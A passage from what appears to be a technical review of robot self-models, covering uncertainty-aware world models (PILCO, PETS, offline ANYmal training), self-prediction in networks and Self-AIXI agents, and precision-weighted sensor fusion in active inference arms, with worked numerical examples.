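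In these experiments, the methods that make the best use of uncertainty don't relearn the body. Cully and colleagues' and Zhang's robots choose each trial partly by how uncertain its outcome is. That uncertainty is about how well a gait or signal pattern will work, whatever the reason, and damage doesn't raise it. In Cully and colleagues' design, it is high from the start because the robot hasn't yet tried the gaits in reality, and a drop in performance starts the search. The systems that relearn a model of the body or its movement mostly react to the size of their prediction errors. Yang's and Domberg and Schildbach's alarms compare the latest error with its usual range, which is closer to the forearm example, but they estimate how large errors normally are, not how uncertain the model is about each part of the body. None of these systems widens the error bar on the part that broke and narrows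 it again as new readings arrive, as the forearm calculation does after a reset.

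## Acting on an uncertain model in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent can use a learned forward model, which predicts the results of its actions, to plan or to practice on simulated experience. The model is reliable only in situations similar to its training data. With an estimate of the model's uncertainty, the agent can avoid actions whose results it can't predict, or choose them if it still needs to learn.

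### How planning exploits a model's errors

Suppose a legged robot has to get as far forward as possible in two moves. It has taken thousands of normal steps, and each one moves it 10 centimeters. It has lunged only a few times, and never from the leaning posture that a lunge leaves it in. Five forward models trained on the same recordings make similar predictions for normal steps but different ones for lunges.

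| Model | First lunge | Second lunge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 cm | −20 cm (falls back) | −8 cm |
| B | 14 cm | 0 cm | 14 cm |
| C | 16 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| D | 18 cm | 20 cm | 38 cm |
| E | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |

Suppose model A is right and the robot would fall if it lunged. If the robot has learned only model E, its planner chooses the lunges because the model predicts that they will cover 60 centimeters, compared with 20 for two normal steps. Model E may fit the recordings just as well as model A. Its error does harm because the planner searches for the highest prediction, and the highest predictions are often overestimates.

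More options make this worse. Suppose 100 untried pairs of moves would each really take the robot 10 centimeters, and the model's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. The highest of the 100 predictions will then average about 35 centimeters. The planner will choose that pair over two normal steps, even though the normal steps would take the robot twice as far.

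Averaging the five models' predictions doesn't prevent the fall, since the average for two lunges is 26 centimeters. But the planner can also subtract the standard deviation of the predictions, which is 2.8 centimeters for the first lunge and 20 for the second. This reduces the score for two lunges to 3.2 centimeters, so the robot takes two normal steps instead.

### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, call unjustified trust in a learned model "model bias". Their method, also called PILCO, starts with random commands and fits a Gaussian process that predicts how the system's state will change over one time step. To predict the following step, PILCO feeds a bell curve covering the possible states back into the model, where a simpler method would feed back only the average prediction. The Gaussian process turns this curve into a new spread of possible states, which the software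 replaces with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. Repeating this to the end of the trajectory carries the uncertainty of each step into the next.

The software then calculates the expected cost of the whole trajectory and adjusts the policy to lower it. It runs the new policy on the real system for a few seconds, adds the recording to its data and repeats the process.

The researchers tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum, which the policy had to swing up and balance by pushing the cart back and forth. PILCO learned to do this from 17.5 seconds of practice, less than a tenth of what earlier methods needed to learn it from scratch. In simulation, it learned to ride a unicycle from about 20 attempts, or 30 seconds of riding. The policy then kept the unicycle upright in about 93 percent of 1,000 test runs.

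To measure the effect of model uncertainty, the researchers also planned with only the Gaussian process's average predictions. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports a success rate of 94.52 percent with model uncertainty and 0 percent without it in a simulated version of the pendulum task.

The version without uncertainty failed differently from the lunging robot. The first random commands never brought the pendulum near the upright position, so the model had no data there and its predicted trajectories never came close to the target. Small changes to the policy barely affected its predicted performance, so the software couldn't find a way to improve it. When the model included uncertainty, part of the bell curve reached the target.

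PILCO's cost function determines whether the policy leads toward uncertain states or away from them. The cost at a distance d from the target is 1 − exp(−d²/2w²), which levels off at 1 far from the target. The width w was 0.25 meters in the simulated pendulum task. If we treat the position as a point on a line, the expected cost is as follows.

| Average predicted position | Standard deviation 0.1 m | Standard deviation 0.5 m |
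|---|---|---|
| 1 m from the target | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| On the target | 0.07 | 0.55 |

An uncertain prediction carries a smaller penalty far from the target, because the pendulum might get close, but a larger penalty on the target. The policy therefore explores at first and becomes cautious near the target, without a separate rule for either.

The size of the uncertainty also matters. A faster method of propagating uncertainty through the trajectory tended to underestimate the variance, and it succeeded about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for the standard method.

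PILCO can also underestimate uncertainty because it treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at each step. If the model's estimate of a motor's strength is wrong, its predictions will probably be off in the same direction at every step. A hundred independent errors of about 1 millimeter add up to roughly 10 millimeters, but a hundred errors in the same direction add up to about 100 millimeters. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge the problem, though their simulations suggested that the predictions usually weren't overconfident.

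### PETS

The usual kind of Gaussian process is slow with large amounts of data and assumes that small changes in a movement have small effects. That assumption is poor for a running robot because its feet keep hitting the ground. Chua, Calandra and colleagues instead used an ensemble of five neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). In their method, PETS, each network trains on its own random sample of the recordings and predicts both an average outcome and the noise around it.

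To evaluate a sequence of actions, the software simulates 20 copies of the robot. At every step, each copy moves to a state drawn at random from one network's prediction. In one version, each copy keeps the same network throughout, so an error in that network's prediction of a motor's strength persists, as it would in reality. The software averages the reward over the copies and searches for sequences with a higher average. The robot performs only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state, which limits the harm from a bad prediction.

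On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as one standard method without a forward model and 1/125 as much as another. It learned all four simulated tasks in the study in fewer than 100 trials.

Chua and colleagues also compared their full method, an ensemble of networks that predict noise, with simpler versions. The full method did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. A single network that predicted noise generally came second, slightly ahead of an ensemble that didn't, and a single network that didn't predict noise came last. More elaborate ways of carrying uncertainty through the predicted trajectory improved results only slightly.

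So the ensemble helped, but much of the benefit may have come from learning a better model rather than from accounting for uncertainty while acting. PETS doesn't penalize disagreement among its models. In the lunge example, it would average the five totals, get 26 centimeters and start lunging, although it could change its plan after the first lunge. Its noise estimates can also be arbitrary in situations unlike the training data, which can disrupt planning.

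### World models on physical robots

A robot that keeps collecting data can discover and correct its model's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) addresses the harder case, where a robot has to learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings. Its model is the ANYmal ensemble that Singh later tested. The ensemble uses the last 32 time steps to predict the robot's speed, rotation and tilt, and the positions, speeds and torques of its joints.

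The policy practices only inside this model. In each round of training, 4,096 imaginary robots walk for 100 steps, or two seconds. For every step, the software subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

The weight λ determines how strongly disagreement among the five predictions counts, and the researchers set it to 1. The lunge example used the same rule.

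The resulting policies worked on a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 humanoid. According to the ETH Zurich project's website, they walked about as well as strong policies trained by conventional reinforcement learning in a simulator, and better when their training data also included recordings from a real robot.

ANYmal collected about an hour of these recordings, or 180,000 time steps, mostly by itself. The software chose random walking commands and rejected any that would take the robot out of a marked area. The recordings contained no falls and lacked the ground-contact labels used to calculate rewards. Training on them alone was not fully stable, so the researchers added simulated data.

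When the penalty was too small, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but the real robot walked unsteadily, ran into things or stopped walking. When the penalty was too large, the robot stood still or made only small movements. Detecting the first failure requires comparing the robot's own reward estimate with its real walking, because the estimate comes from the same model whose errors the policy has exploited. The researchers tuned λ and expect other tasks to need different values.

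The penalty also discourages exploration. Pathak and colleagues rewarded their agents for the same kind of disagreement that Li and colleagues penalize. Movements an agent can't predict are worth trying while it can still collect data, but a robot that has to walk with the data it already has should avoid them.

Singh found that the ensemble's standard deviations were 6.6 times too small one step ahead. If the lunge models' disagreement were too small by the same factor, the penalty would shrink from 22.8 to 3.5 centimeters, leaving the lunges with a score of 22.5, and the robot would fall after all. Raising λ can compensate for a constant factor, which may be why a tuned penalty works on real robots despite the overconfidence. But Singh found that the factor grew to 31 over 100 steps, so no single λ can make the penalty match the accumulated error. Singh trained no policies, so how much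 this affects walking is unknown.

The penalty passes USE because it changes what the policy learns, but it applies only during training. The finished policy receives joint readings and a walking command, not the ensemble's disagreement. If ANYmal steps onto ice and the world model's predictions become unreliable, the policy does not adjust the robot's walking in response to that unreliability. PETS runs its ensemble before every action, which would make such a response possible but require much more computing on the robot.

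Training the world model and the policy on the same objective can create further errors for the policy to exploit. According to *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), the model may learn to predict overly optimistic outcomes, which the policy then pursues even though this worsens real performance. The survey recommends training them separately.

### Body or surroundings

All these models predict the combined effect of the body and its surroundings. Suppose a robot's speed equals the commanded speed times the strength of its motors times the grip of the floor, where 1 is normal for both. The command is 0.5 meters per second, but the robot moves at 0.4. The motors may have a strength of 0.8 on a floor with normal grip, or normal strength on a floor with a grip of 0.8. Any other pair of values whose product is 0.8 fits equally well.

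Repeating the command on the same floor won't tell the robot whether its motors are weak. Every model in an ensemble could learn to predict 0.4 meters per second, and their disagreement would disappear without revealing the cause of that speed. The robot could test its motors by lifting a leg and swinging it, since a weak motor would be slow in the air too. An ensemble's disagreement is about what will happen next, so low disagreement doesn't mean that the robot knows its own body. On its own, this kind of estimate fails SUBJECT.

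The usual vocabulary obscures a robot's uncertainty about its own body by grouping the body with its surroundings. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* divides prediction into an "agent", which chooses the actions, and a "universe", which determines their effects. The universe includes both the robot's legs and the floor.

Some walking robots deliberately estimate the state of their body and surroundings together. In *RMA* (2021), a robot estimates a short list of numbers that summarizes its current conditions, and its policy uses them to adjust the gait. When the researchers covered the robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily surface, the numbers changed as it began to slip. They stayed changed after its gait had roughly recovered, which is useful because the floor was still slippery. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses one such list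 for ground friction, motor friction and the robot's mass. The robot may not be able to infer all of these from its recent commands and joint readings, so the researchers trained the policy further to walk with an imperfect estimate. Such an estimate is enough to keep the robot upright, but not to decide whether to repair a motor.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives a four-legged robot an explicit representation of changes to its body. The researchers either restricted the joints of one leg to 30 percent of their normal range or loaded 5 kilograms onto the trunk. The robot walked steadily when it updated the representation and failed when it didn't. Both tests on the real robot changed its body, so they don't show whether a slippery floor would also alter the representation.

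Two recent world models separate the effects of an agent's actions from changes that happen anyway. *DWM* (2026) adds a network component to predict changes that don't depend on the action. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of hypothetical cases to separate the agent's movement from outside movement in camera images.

These methods could help a robot ignore a ball rolling past, but they don't separate the body from its surroundings. A slippery floor changes what the robot's own actions do, so the methods would group its effect with that of a weak motor. But an arm may sag under its own weight whatever the command, and the model could treat this as an outside change.

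*The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) uses two separate functions to model a robot handling objects. One calculates the robot's next state from its current state and action, and the other calculates how the environment responds. This separation is reasonable for an arm moving freely above a table. For a walking robot, the first function would also need the ground as an input, because the legs push against it at every step.

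### When a self-model pays for itself

In *On the origins of self-modeling* (2022), Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues asked which robots benefit most from a self-model. On six simulated robots, they compared policies trained inside a self-model, as in Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 simulations, with policies trained directly on the same amount of data.

With 1,000 recorded steps, the self-model's advantage grew with the number of ways the robot's body could move, and this number accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the advantage (R² = 0.90). But this estimate comes from only six robots. If we treat them as independent points, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval for R² of about 0.36 to 0.99.

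The researchers also tested a real four-legged robot with 12 motors, using 6,000 recorded steps. The robot walked forward with the policy trained in the self-model, and they report a 3,000 percent improvement over the directly trained policy. The percentage is so large partly because the robot never walked forward with the directly trained policy, so almost any progress would have been a large multiple of that result.

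Data savings depend as much on the amount of data as on the robot's body. In the 2019 simulations, the savings shrank for both the humanoid and simpler robots as their self-models received more recordings. The table shows how many times as much data direct training needed to match a policy trained in the self-model.

| Simulated robot | Self-model trained on 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
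|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 40 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 118 | 14.7 | 1.67 |
| Four-legged ant | 212 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 526 | 33.9 | 10 |

A self-model is most useful when the body is complicated and data is scarce. On a hopper with 100,000 recorded steps, it saved only a third of the data. With that many steps, a rival method saved more data than the self-model on every robot except the humanoid.

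These policies worked outside their self-models without any uncertainty estimate, so a penalty isn't always necessary, even when a policy is trained entirely inside a learned model. Random movements may have covered enough of what these robots needed to do. Li and colleagues' walking robots fell without a penalty, but they had to learn from recordings of other policies.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that complex organisms benefit from separating a model of themselves from a model of everything else, and that this advantage may have contributed to the evolution of self-awareness. Their experiments don't test that separation. The robots learned from movements on the ground, so friction and contact shaped the self-model along with the legs and motors. The comparison shows the value of learning a forward model before learning a policy. To test the separation, researchers could give one robot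 separate models of its body and the floor, give another a single combined model, train both on the same data, and then change only the floor. If Kwiatkowski and colleagues are right, the first robot should need less new data to walk well again, because it could keep its body model.

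## Predicting one's own future actions, states and errors

A forward model of the body predicts what a command will do, but not which command the agent will choose. Some agents and networks learn to predict their own future sensations, network computations, actions or errors. These self-models are harder to check than a body model because an agent can make a prediction about its own behavior true or false by changing what it does, whereas its forearm stays the same length whatever the model predicts.

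### What the body will feel

*Learning Awareness Models* (Amos, Dinh and colleagues, 2018) simulated a robot hand with 13 motors and no camera. In each trial, a box, a cylinder or an ellipsoid lay under the hand. The hand's 132 sensor readings covered only its own joint positions and speeds, motor forces, fingertip accelerations, and pressure on the fingers and palm, so it could detect the object only by touching it.

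A trained forward model predicts these sensor readings up to 100 steps ahead. It keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes what has happened so far. One network updates this state for each planned command, another corrects it when new readings arrive, and a third turns it into a prediction for every sensor. Each prediction is a weighted mixture of two bell curves, so it can represent two possible outcomes, such as a finger stopping at either two centimeters or four.

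After training the model, the researchers froze it and trained a separate classifier to identify the object's shape from the model's internal state. The classifier succeeded even when the hand had opened and was no longer touching anything. Nobody had given the forward model the shape, but predicting what the next grasp would feel like required it. The same approach also recovered the orientation of a foam wedge from 1,140 recordings of a real 24-joint hand grasping it.

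In simulation, the hand could also choose movements with uncertain results. The software measured uncertainty by the Rényi entropy of each prediction,

H₂ = −log ∫ f(x)² dx

where f is the predicted distribution of a sensor reading. For a single bell curve, this equals the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant, so movements with high entropy are those whose results the model predicts with low precision. When the software sought high entropy, the hand played with the object. When the researchers reversed the goal, the hand pulled away from it. Models trained on the playful movements were better for planning a new task, pressing as hard as possible with the fingertips, than models trained on random movements. But the researchers had to add some random noise to the chosen movements, because otherwise the recordings were too much alike.

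This model gives a standard deviation for every prediction about its own body, and the hand acts on that uncertainty, so the model passes USE. It doesn't pass SUBJECT, because the entropy doesn't separate uncertainty due to poor training from uncertainty about an object the hand hasn't yet explored. These were the only two sources, since the simulation was deterministic apart from the unknown object. Amos and colleagues also assume that the body stays the same. If a finger motor weakened, the model might attribute the change to an unfamiliar object.

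### What the network will compute

A network can also learn to predict its own internal activity. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) applies this to agents that play Atari video games. The agent's network compresses each game screen into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict its representations of later screens. The method set a new record on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of practice per game.

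Because the network produces both the predictions and their targets, it could predict perfectly by representing every screen as the same list of zeros, but those predictions would be useless. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies two conditions that prevent this. The part of the network that makes predictions has to learn faster than the part that makes representations, and each training step has to move the prediction toward the target while treating the target as fixed. In an idealized case, the representation then captures how the states of the game lead to one another.

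Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, deliberately let both sides move. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to output the activations of some of their own neurons. Training minimized

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

Here L_c is the classification error, a is the list of n actual activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Training can reduce the second term by improving â or by making a easier to predict. The classification task presumably prevents the activations from becoming constant, since they must vary for the network to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

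The self-predicting networks became simpler by two measures. The weights in their final layer were more tightly clustered, and they effectively used fewer parameters, according to a statistical estimate. Accuracy barely changed on most tasks and rose slightly on the film reviews. Small networks failed to learn to classify digits when the researchers gave self-prediction too much weight.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns to model itself also becomes easier for others to predict, which might help it cooperate, but they tested only classifiers, not agents that interact. The task was also easier for their digit network than "self-prediction" suggests, because the final layer received as input the same hidden activations it had to output, and in principle could have copied them. Training did simplify the network, but this doesn't show that it learned to anticipate anything.

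*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a more demanding task, in which the network predicts how its function would change if someone altered part of its internal structure. This is closer to motor babbling because the training data come from interventions and their results.

Neither the game-playing agents nor Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers model a body. The classifiers predict a single value for each activation, such as 0.7, with no variance to indicate how far off the prediction might be.

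### What the agent will do

Predicting one's own actions is circular if the prediction can affect the choice. Suppose a robot turns left whenever its self-model predicts a right turn, and right whenever it predicts a left turn. Any definite prediction will be wrong, but the self-model can correctly give each turn a 50 percent probability if the robot then chooses at random. Real agents rarely contradict their predictions so consistently, but any agent that consults a prediction before acting might then act differently from what was predicted.

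The most developed theory of such agents builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI, which no computer could run, considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans over all its possible future actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early account of AIXI, mentions the option of also treating the agent's own actions as random variables.

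In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues developed this idea into Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It keeps a weighted list of policies it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each policy's weight depends on how accurately that policy has predicted the agent's actions. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes Q(h, a), the future reward it expects after history h if it takes a now and afterward behaves as its self-model predicts.

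Suppose a robot has two candidate policies, each of which either takes a normal step or lunges. The cautious policy takes a normal step 90 percent of the time, and the bold one 20 percent. If the robot weights the two policies equally, it predicts a normal step with probability 0.55. After it takes one, the cautious policy's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.55 = 0.82, and the predicted probability of another normal step rises to 0.77.

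The robot has to choose between a ledge and a detour. The ledge is worth 10 if the robot's next move there is a normal step and −20 if it is a lunge. The detour is worth 2 either way.

| Predicted probability of a normal step | Expected value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −3.5 | Detour |
| 0.77 | 3.2 | Ledge |

AIXI would value the ledge at 10 because it would also plan to take the normal step. Self-AIXI takes the ledge only once it assigns a high enough probability to acting cautiously there. At first it underestimates this probability, because once on the ledge it would compare the two moves and choose the normal step. It learns this by observing its own choices. The circularity does no immediate harm because the agent chooses its current action afresh and uses the self-model only for later ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form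 (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

Self-AIXI can in principle learn to act as if it planned far ahead. At first, it improves only its current action. Once its self-model predicts similar improvements in its later actions, the agent in effect plans two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behavior approaches AIXI's over time, but only under extra assumptions.

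One assumption is that the agent's actual policy is on its list of candidates, with a weight above zero. This condition, called a grain of truth, brings back the circularity, because the policy depends on the agent's beliefs, which depend on the list. Adding the policy to the list can therefore change the policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that Catt and colleagues never proved that their list meets this condition. It shows that the condition can be met with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random, much like the contrary robot with its 50 percent prediction.

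The other main assumption is that trying an unusual action doesn't leave the agent much further from optimal behavior than its usual actions do. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for AIXI's standard way of weighting hypotheses by constructing a case in which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the assumption by making the agent occasionally act at random and proves that this version becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

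### Agents as part of the world they predict

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions update only the former and its observations only the latter. Meulemans and colleagues instead combine the two. Their agents weigh hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which specifies both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. When the agent takes action a, the weight w of each universe λ changes to

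new w(λ) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a)

where λ(a) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a) is its average probability across all of them. The function ρ serves as the agent's self-model. Its own action is now evidence about the world.

Predicting one's own actions matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 3 − 2p, so it cooperates when p is above 0.75. In standard game theory, the agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the agent should use its own choice as evidence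 of what the copy will do.

Such an agent must never be certain of what it will do. If its self-model gave an action a probability of zero, the update would divide by zero when the agent considered that action, and the agent couldn't work out what would follow. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible sequence of actions and observations must have a probability above zero.

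If the true universe, including the agent, also has a positive starting weight w, the agent's predictions of itself and its surroundings converge on the truth. The total expected prediction error over all time, measured as lost information, is at most −log₂ w bits, which is 10 bits for a starting weight of 1/1,024.

A robot can predict its own actions accurately and still behave poorly. It might believe that lunging would be disastrous, never lunge, and so never find out that lunging is safe. Its self-model could then be confident and perfectly accurate about what the robot does, while its beliefs about what it doesn't do stay wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, non-random behavior, some set of beliefs makes that behavior look best and is never contradicted by experience. Treating actions as evidence can make this problem worse, because the robot may take any departure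 from its habits as a sign that it is in a bad universe.

These theories provide a full probability distribution over the agent's own actions, which none of the body models does. Self-AIXI uses this distribution in every choice, as the ledge example shows, but Meulemans and colleagues' ideal planner does not use its self-model when choosing an action, because it plans all its later actions itself. Neither theory includes a body. The agent's actions are commands and whatever comes back is an observation, so a weak motor counts as part of the environment, as a slippery floor does. The results are also theorems about agents that no computer can run. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

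### How wrong the agent will be

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built a system that predicts its own errors. Their agent was a simulated sphere with a camera in a 10-by-10-meter room. It could roll, turn, and apply forces to any visible object within two meters. One network, the world model, learned how actions change what the camera sees. In the main version, it inferred each action from the images before and after it.

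A second network, which the researchers call the self-model, predicted how badly the world model would do. Given the latest images and a proposed action a, it output a probability p_i(c) for each possible size c of the world model's error, i steps ahead. The software reduced these probabilities to a single score and chose actions with higher scores more often:

σ(a) = Σ_i Σ_c c · p_i(c)

probability of a ∝ exp(β σ(a))

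An action's score is its expected error summed over the coming steps, and β determines how strongly the agent prefers high scores. With β at 5, the agent is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to choose an action with a score of 0.5 as one with a score of 0.1.

The agent first learned to predict its own rolling and turning, and the world model's error fell. The error then rose as the agent turned its attention to objects, which were harder to predict. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent brought the objects together and played with both. The table compares the agent with one that had the same world model but acted at random, in a room with one object.

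| | Random actions | Actions chosen for expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in view and within reach | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy in inferring its own forward motion near objects | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy in inferring the force it applied | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy in inferring the twist it applied | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Objects identified correctly, out of 16 shapes | 12.3% | 28.5% |

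Seeking out errors clearly improved the data, though it helped only a little with inferring twists. Like predictions of action, predictions of error are circular, but in a different way. When the agent goes where it expects to be wrong, the world model learns and the error shrinks, so the self-model has to keep updating its predictions.

Some prediction errors never shrink. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still regardless of the force, so the agent can't infer the force from the images. An agent that seeks error may therefore keep pressing. Pathak and colleagues' reward for disagreement avoids this kind of problem when outcomes are random. Haber and colleagues tried predicting compressed representations of the images instead, but were unsure whether this fully solved the problem.

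Of all these systems, Haber and colleagues' comes closest to estimating precision, because it includes a network that predicts the model's error. If the model's predictions are right on average, its expected squared error equals the variance of the outcomes around them, which is the inverse of precision. The network can also learn when its estimate is out of date, since every new error is a training example.

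The likeness is limited. The world model doesn't use squared error, and its expected error mixes noise, model uncertainty and plain mistakes. The self-model outputs a distribution, but the score keeps only its average, so an action certain to produce an error of 0.5 ranks the same as one equally likely to produce 0 or 1. Most of the error also concerns objects, and the sphere has no joints. The researchers repeated the experiment with the sphere's maximum speed and the room's dimensions halved, but only to check that the main results held. To test TRACKING and SUBJECT, they could have made an already trained sphere turn more slowly and checked whether the expected error rose for turning but not for pushing.

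The two quantities also control different things. In the forearm calculation, precision sets the gain. Haber and colleagues' self-model determines where the agent collects data, but not how strongly the world model learns from each error.

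## Letting estimated reliability decide between vision and joint sensing

Active inference controllers use each sensor's precision as a gain throughout a movement. They estimate the robot's joint angles and compare each sensor's reading with the one this estimate predicts. The sensor's precision determines how far the error shifts the estimate and, through the motor command, the arm.

### One joint and two sensors

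Suppose an elbow has an encoder, which measures the angle inside the joint, and a camera whose software converts each image into an angle. Let μ be the believed angle, s_e and s_c the readings from the encoder and the camera, and Π_e and Π_c their precisions. At each step, the belief changes by

k × [Π_e(s_e − μ) + Π_c(s_c − μ)]

where k is a small step size. If the encoder has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the camera one of 2 degrees, their precisions are 1 and 0.25. Say the belief is 30 degrees, the encoder reads 32 and the camera reads 36. The weighted errors are 1 × 2 = 2 and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. With k at 0.1, the belief rises by 0.35 degrees. It keeps rising until the two weighted errors cancel, at 32.8 degrees. This is the same precision-weighted average that the gain formula gives, reached in small steps.

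To make the arm move, the designer adds a third error to the belief's update, Π_g(goal − μ), which pulls the belief toward the goal. The motor command changes by

−c × [Π_e(s_e − μ) + Π_c(s_c − μ)]

where c is another step size. Suppose the elbow is at 30 degrees, the goal is 40 and Π_g is 1.25. The belief moves toward 35 degrees, halfway between the readings and the goal. Both readings are then 5 degrees below the belief, so the weighted sum is −6.25 and the command rises. The motor turns the elbow until the readings, the belief and the goal all agree at 40 degrees.

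Now suppose the encoder freezes at 30 degrees before the elbow starts to move. The table shows what happens if the controller keeps the encoder's precision at 1, lowers it to 0.01, or sets it to zero.

| Precision of the frozen encoder | Belief from the sensors alone when the elbow is really at 40° | Where the elbow stops when the goal is 40° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32° | 80° |
| 0.01 | 39.6° | 40.4° |
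| 0 | 40° | 40° |

With fixed precision, the elbow overshoots its 40-degree goal by 40 degrees. It can stop only when the belief has reached the goal and the weighted errors cancel. The encoder, frozen at 30 degrees, contributes 1 × (30 − 40) = −10, so the camera must contribute +10. At a precision of 0.25, this requires a camera reading of 80 degrees, because 0.25 × (80 − 40) = 10.

### Estimating posture from vision, touch and joint sensing

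In *Adaptive robot body learning and estimation through predictive coding*, Lanillos and Cheng (2018) used the perception half of this scheme on a real robot arm. They estimated the angles of two shoulder joints and an elbow from noisy joint readings, a camera in the robot's head and artificial skin on the arm.

The camera reports the hand's position in pixels, so the robot first learned a forward model g that predicts this position from the joint angles. The model was a Gaussian process, and the researchers illustrate it with one trained on 46 samples. The visual part of the update is

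g′(μ) × Π_c × (s_c − g(μ))

where g′(μ) is how far the predicted image position shifts when a joint turns slightly. Another term draws the belief toward the camera's view of a person's hand when that person touches the arm.

With joint readings alone, the method was about as accurate as a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method that also weights readings by their precision. With vision alone, it couldn't estimate the elbow angle, because the training movements provided no information about the elbow. But vision helped when one of the three joint sensors was missing.

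The researchers then added a false offset to one shoulder sensor. Vision pulled that joint's estimate back toward its true angle but pushed the other shoulder joint's estimate away from its own. The update split the correction between the two joints because the camera shows only the hand's position, which depends on both.

The robot was also prone to something like the rubber hand illusion. A person touched its arm while the camera saw the touch in a different place. When the seen and felt touches happened at the same time, the estimated position of the arm drifted toward the position the camera saw.

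Lanillos and Cheng set all the variances by hand, at 1 for each joint and 5 for each image coordinate. If the joint variances described real noise in radians, a typical joint reading would be off by 57 degrees. The numbers seem to be tuning weights that balance the terms of the update, not measurements of sensor reliability.

### Recognizing itself in a mirror

*Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020) added action. A humanoid robot, TIAGo, waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror at irregular intervals. It used the weighted errors to adjust both its belief about its posture and the speeds of its joints. After about ten seconds of waving, a neural network had learned where the hand would appear in the image.

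The robot then accumulated evidence about whether the moving object in view was itself, raising its estimate of that probability when it predicted the image accurately and lowering it when the image was surprising. A separate classifier, trained beforehand, checked whether the direction of movement in the image matched the arm's motion.

TIAGo recognized itself in all 100 mirror trials, ten at each of ten positions. It also rejected a similar robot that made the same movements at different times, and a person who tried to copy it. The researchers expect it would accept another body as itself if that body moved in perfect synchrony with it. The method also assumes that only one thing in view is moving.

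The assumed visual precision affects this judgment. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, an image with a 30-pixel error is about 90 times less likely than a perfect match. With a standard deviation of 30 pixels, it is only 1.6 times less likely, and the robot could mistake a stranger's hand for its own. The researchers found the variances crucial for tolerating the robot's own noise while rejecting others, but they set the main ones in advance.

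### Arms that stop trusting a broken sensor

In 2020 Corrado Pezzato and colleagues used the prediction errors to detect failing sensors on a simulated two-joint arm. When a sensor's weighted error crossed a threshold, the controller set that sensor's precision to zero. According to a survey by Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, the arm recovered from frozen encoders and a misaligned camera, but the method could raise false alarms when the goal changed. A goal can produce errors in healthy sensors by pulling the belief away from their readings, as in the elbow example, where the goal of 40 degrees gave both sensors errors of 5 degrees.

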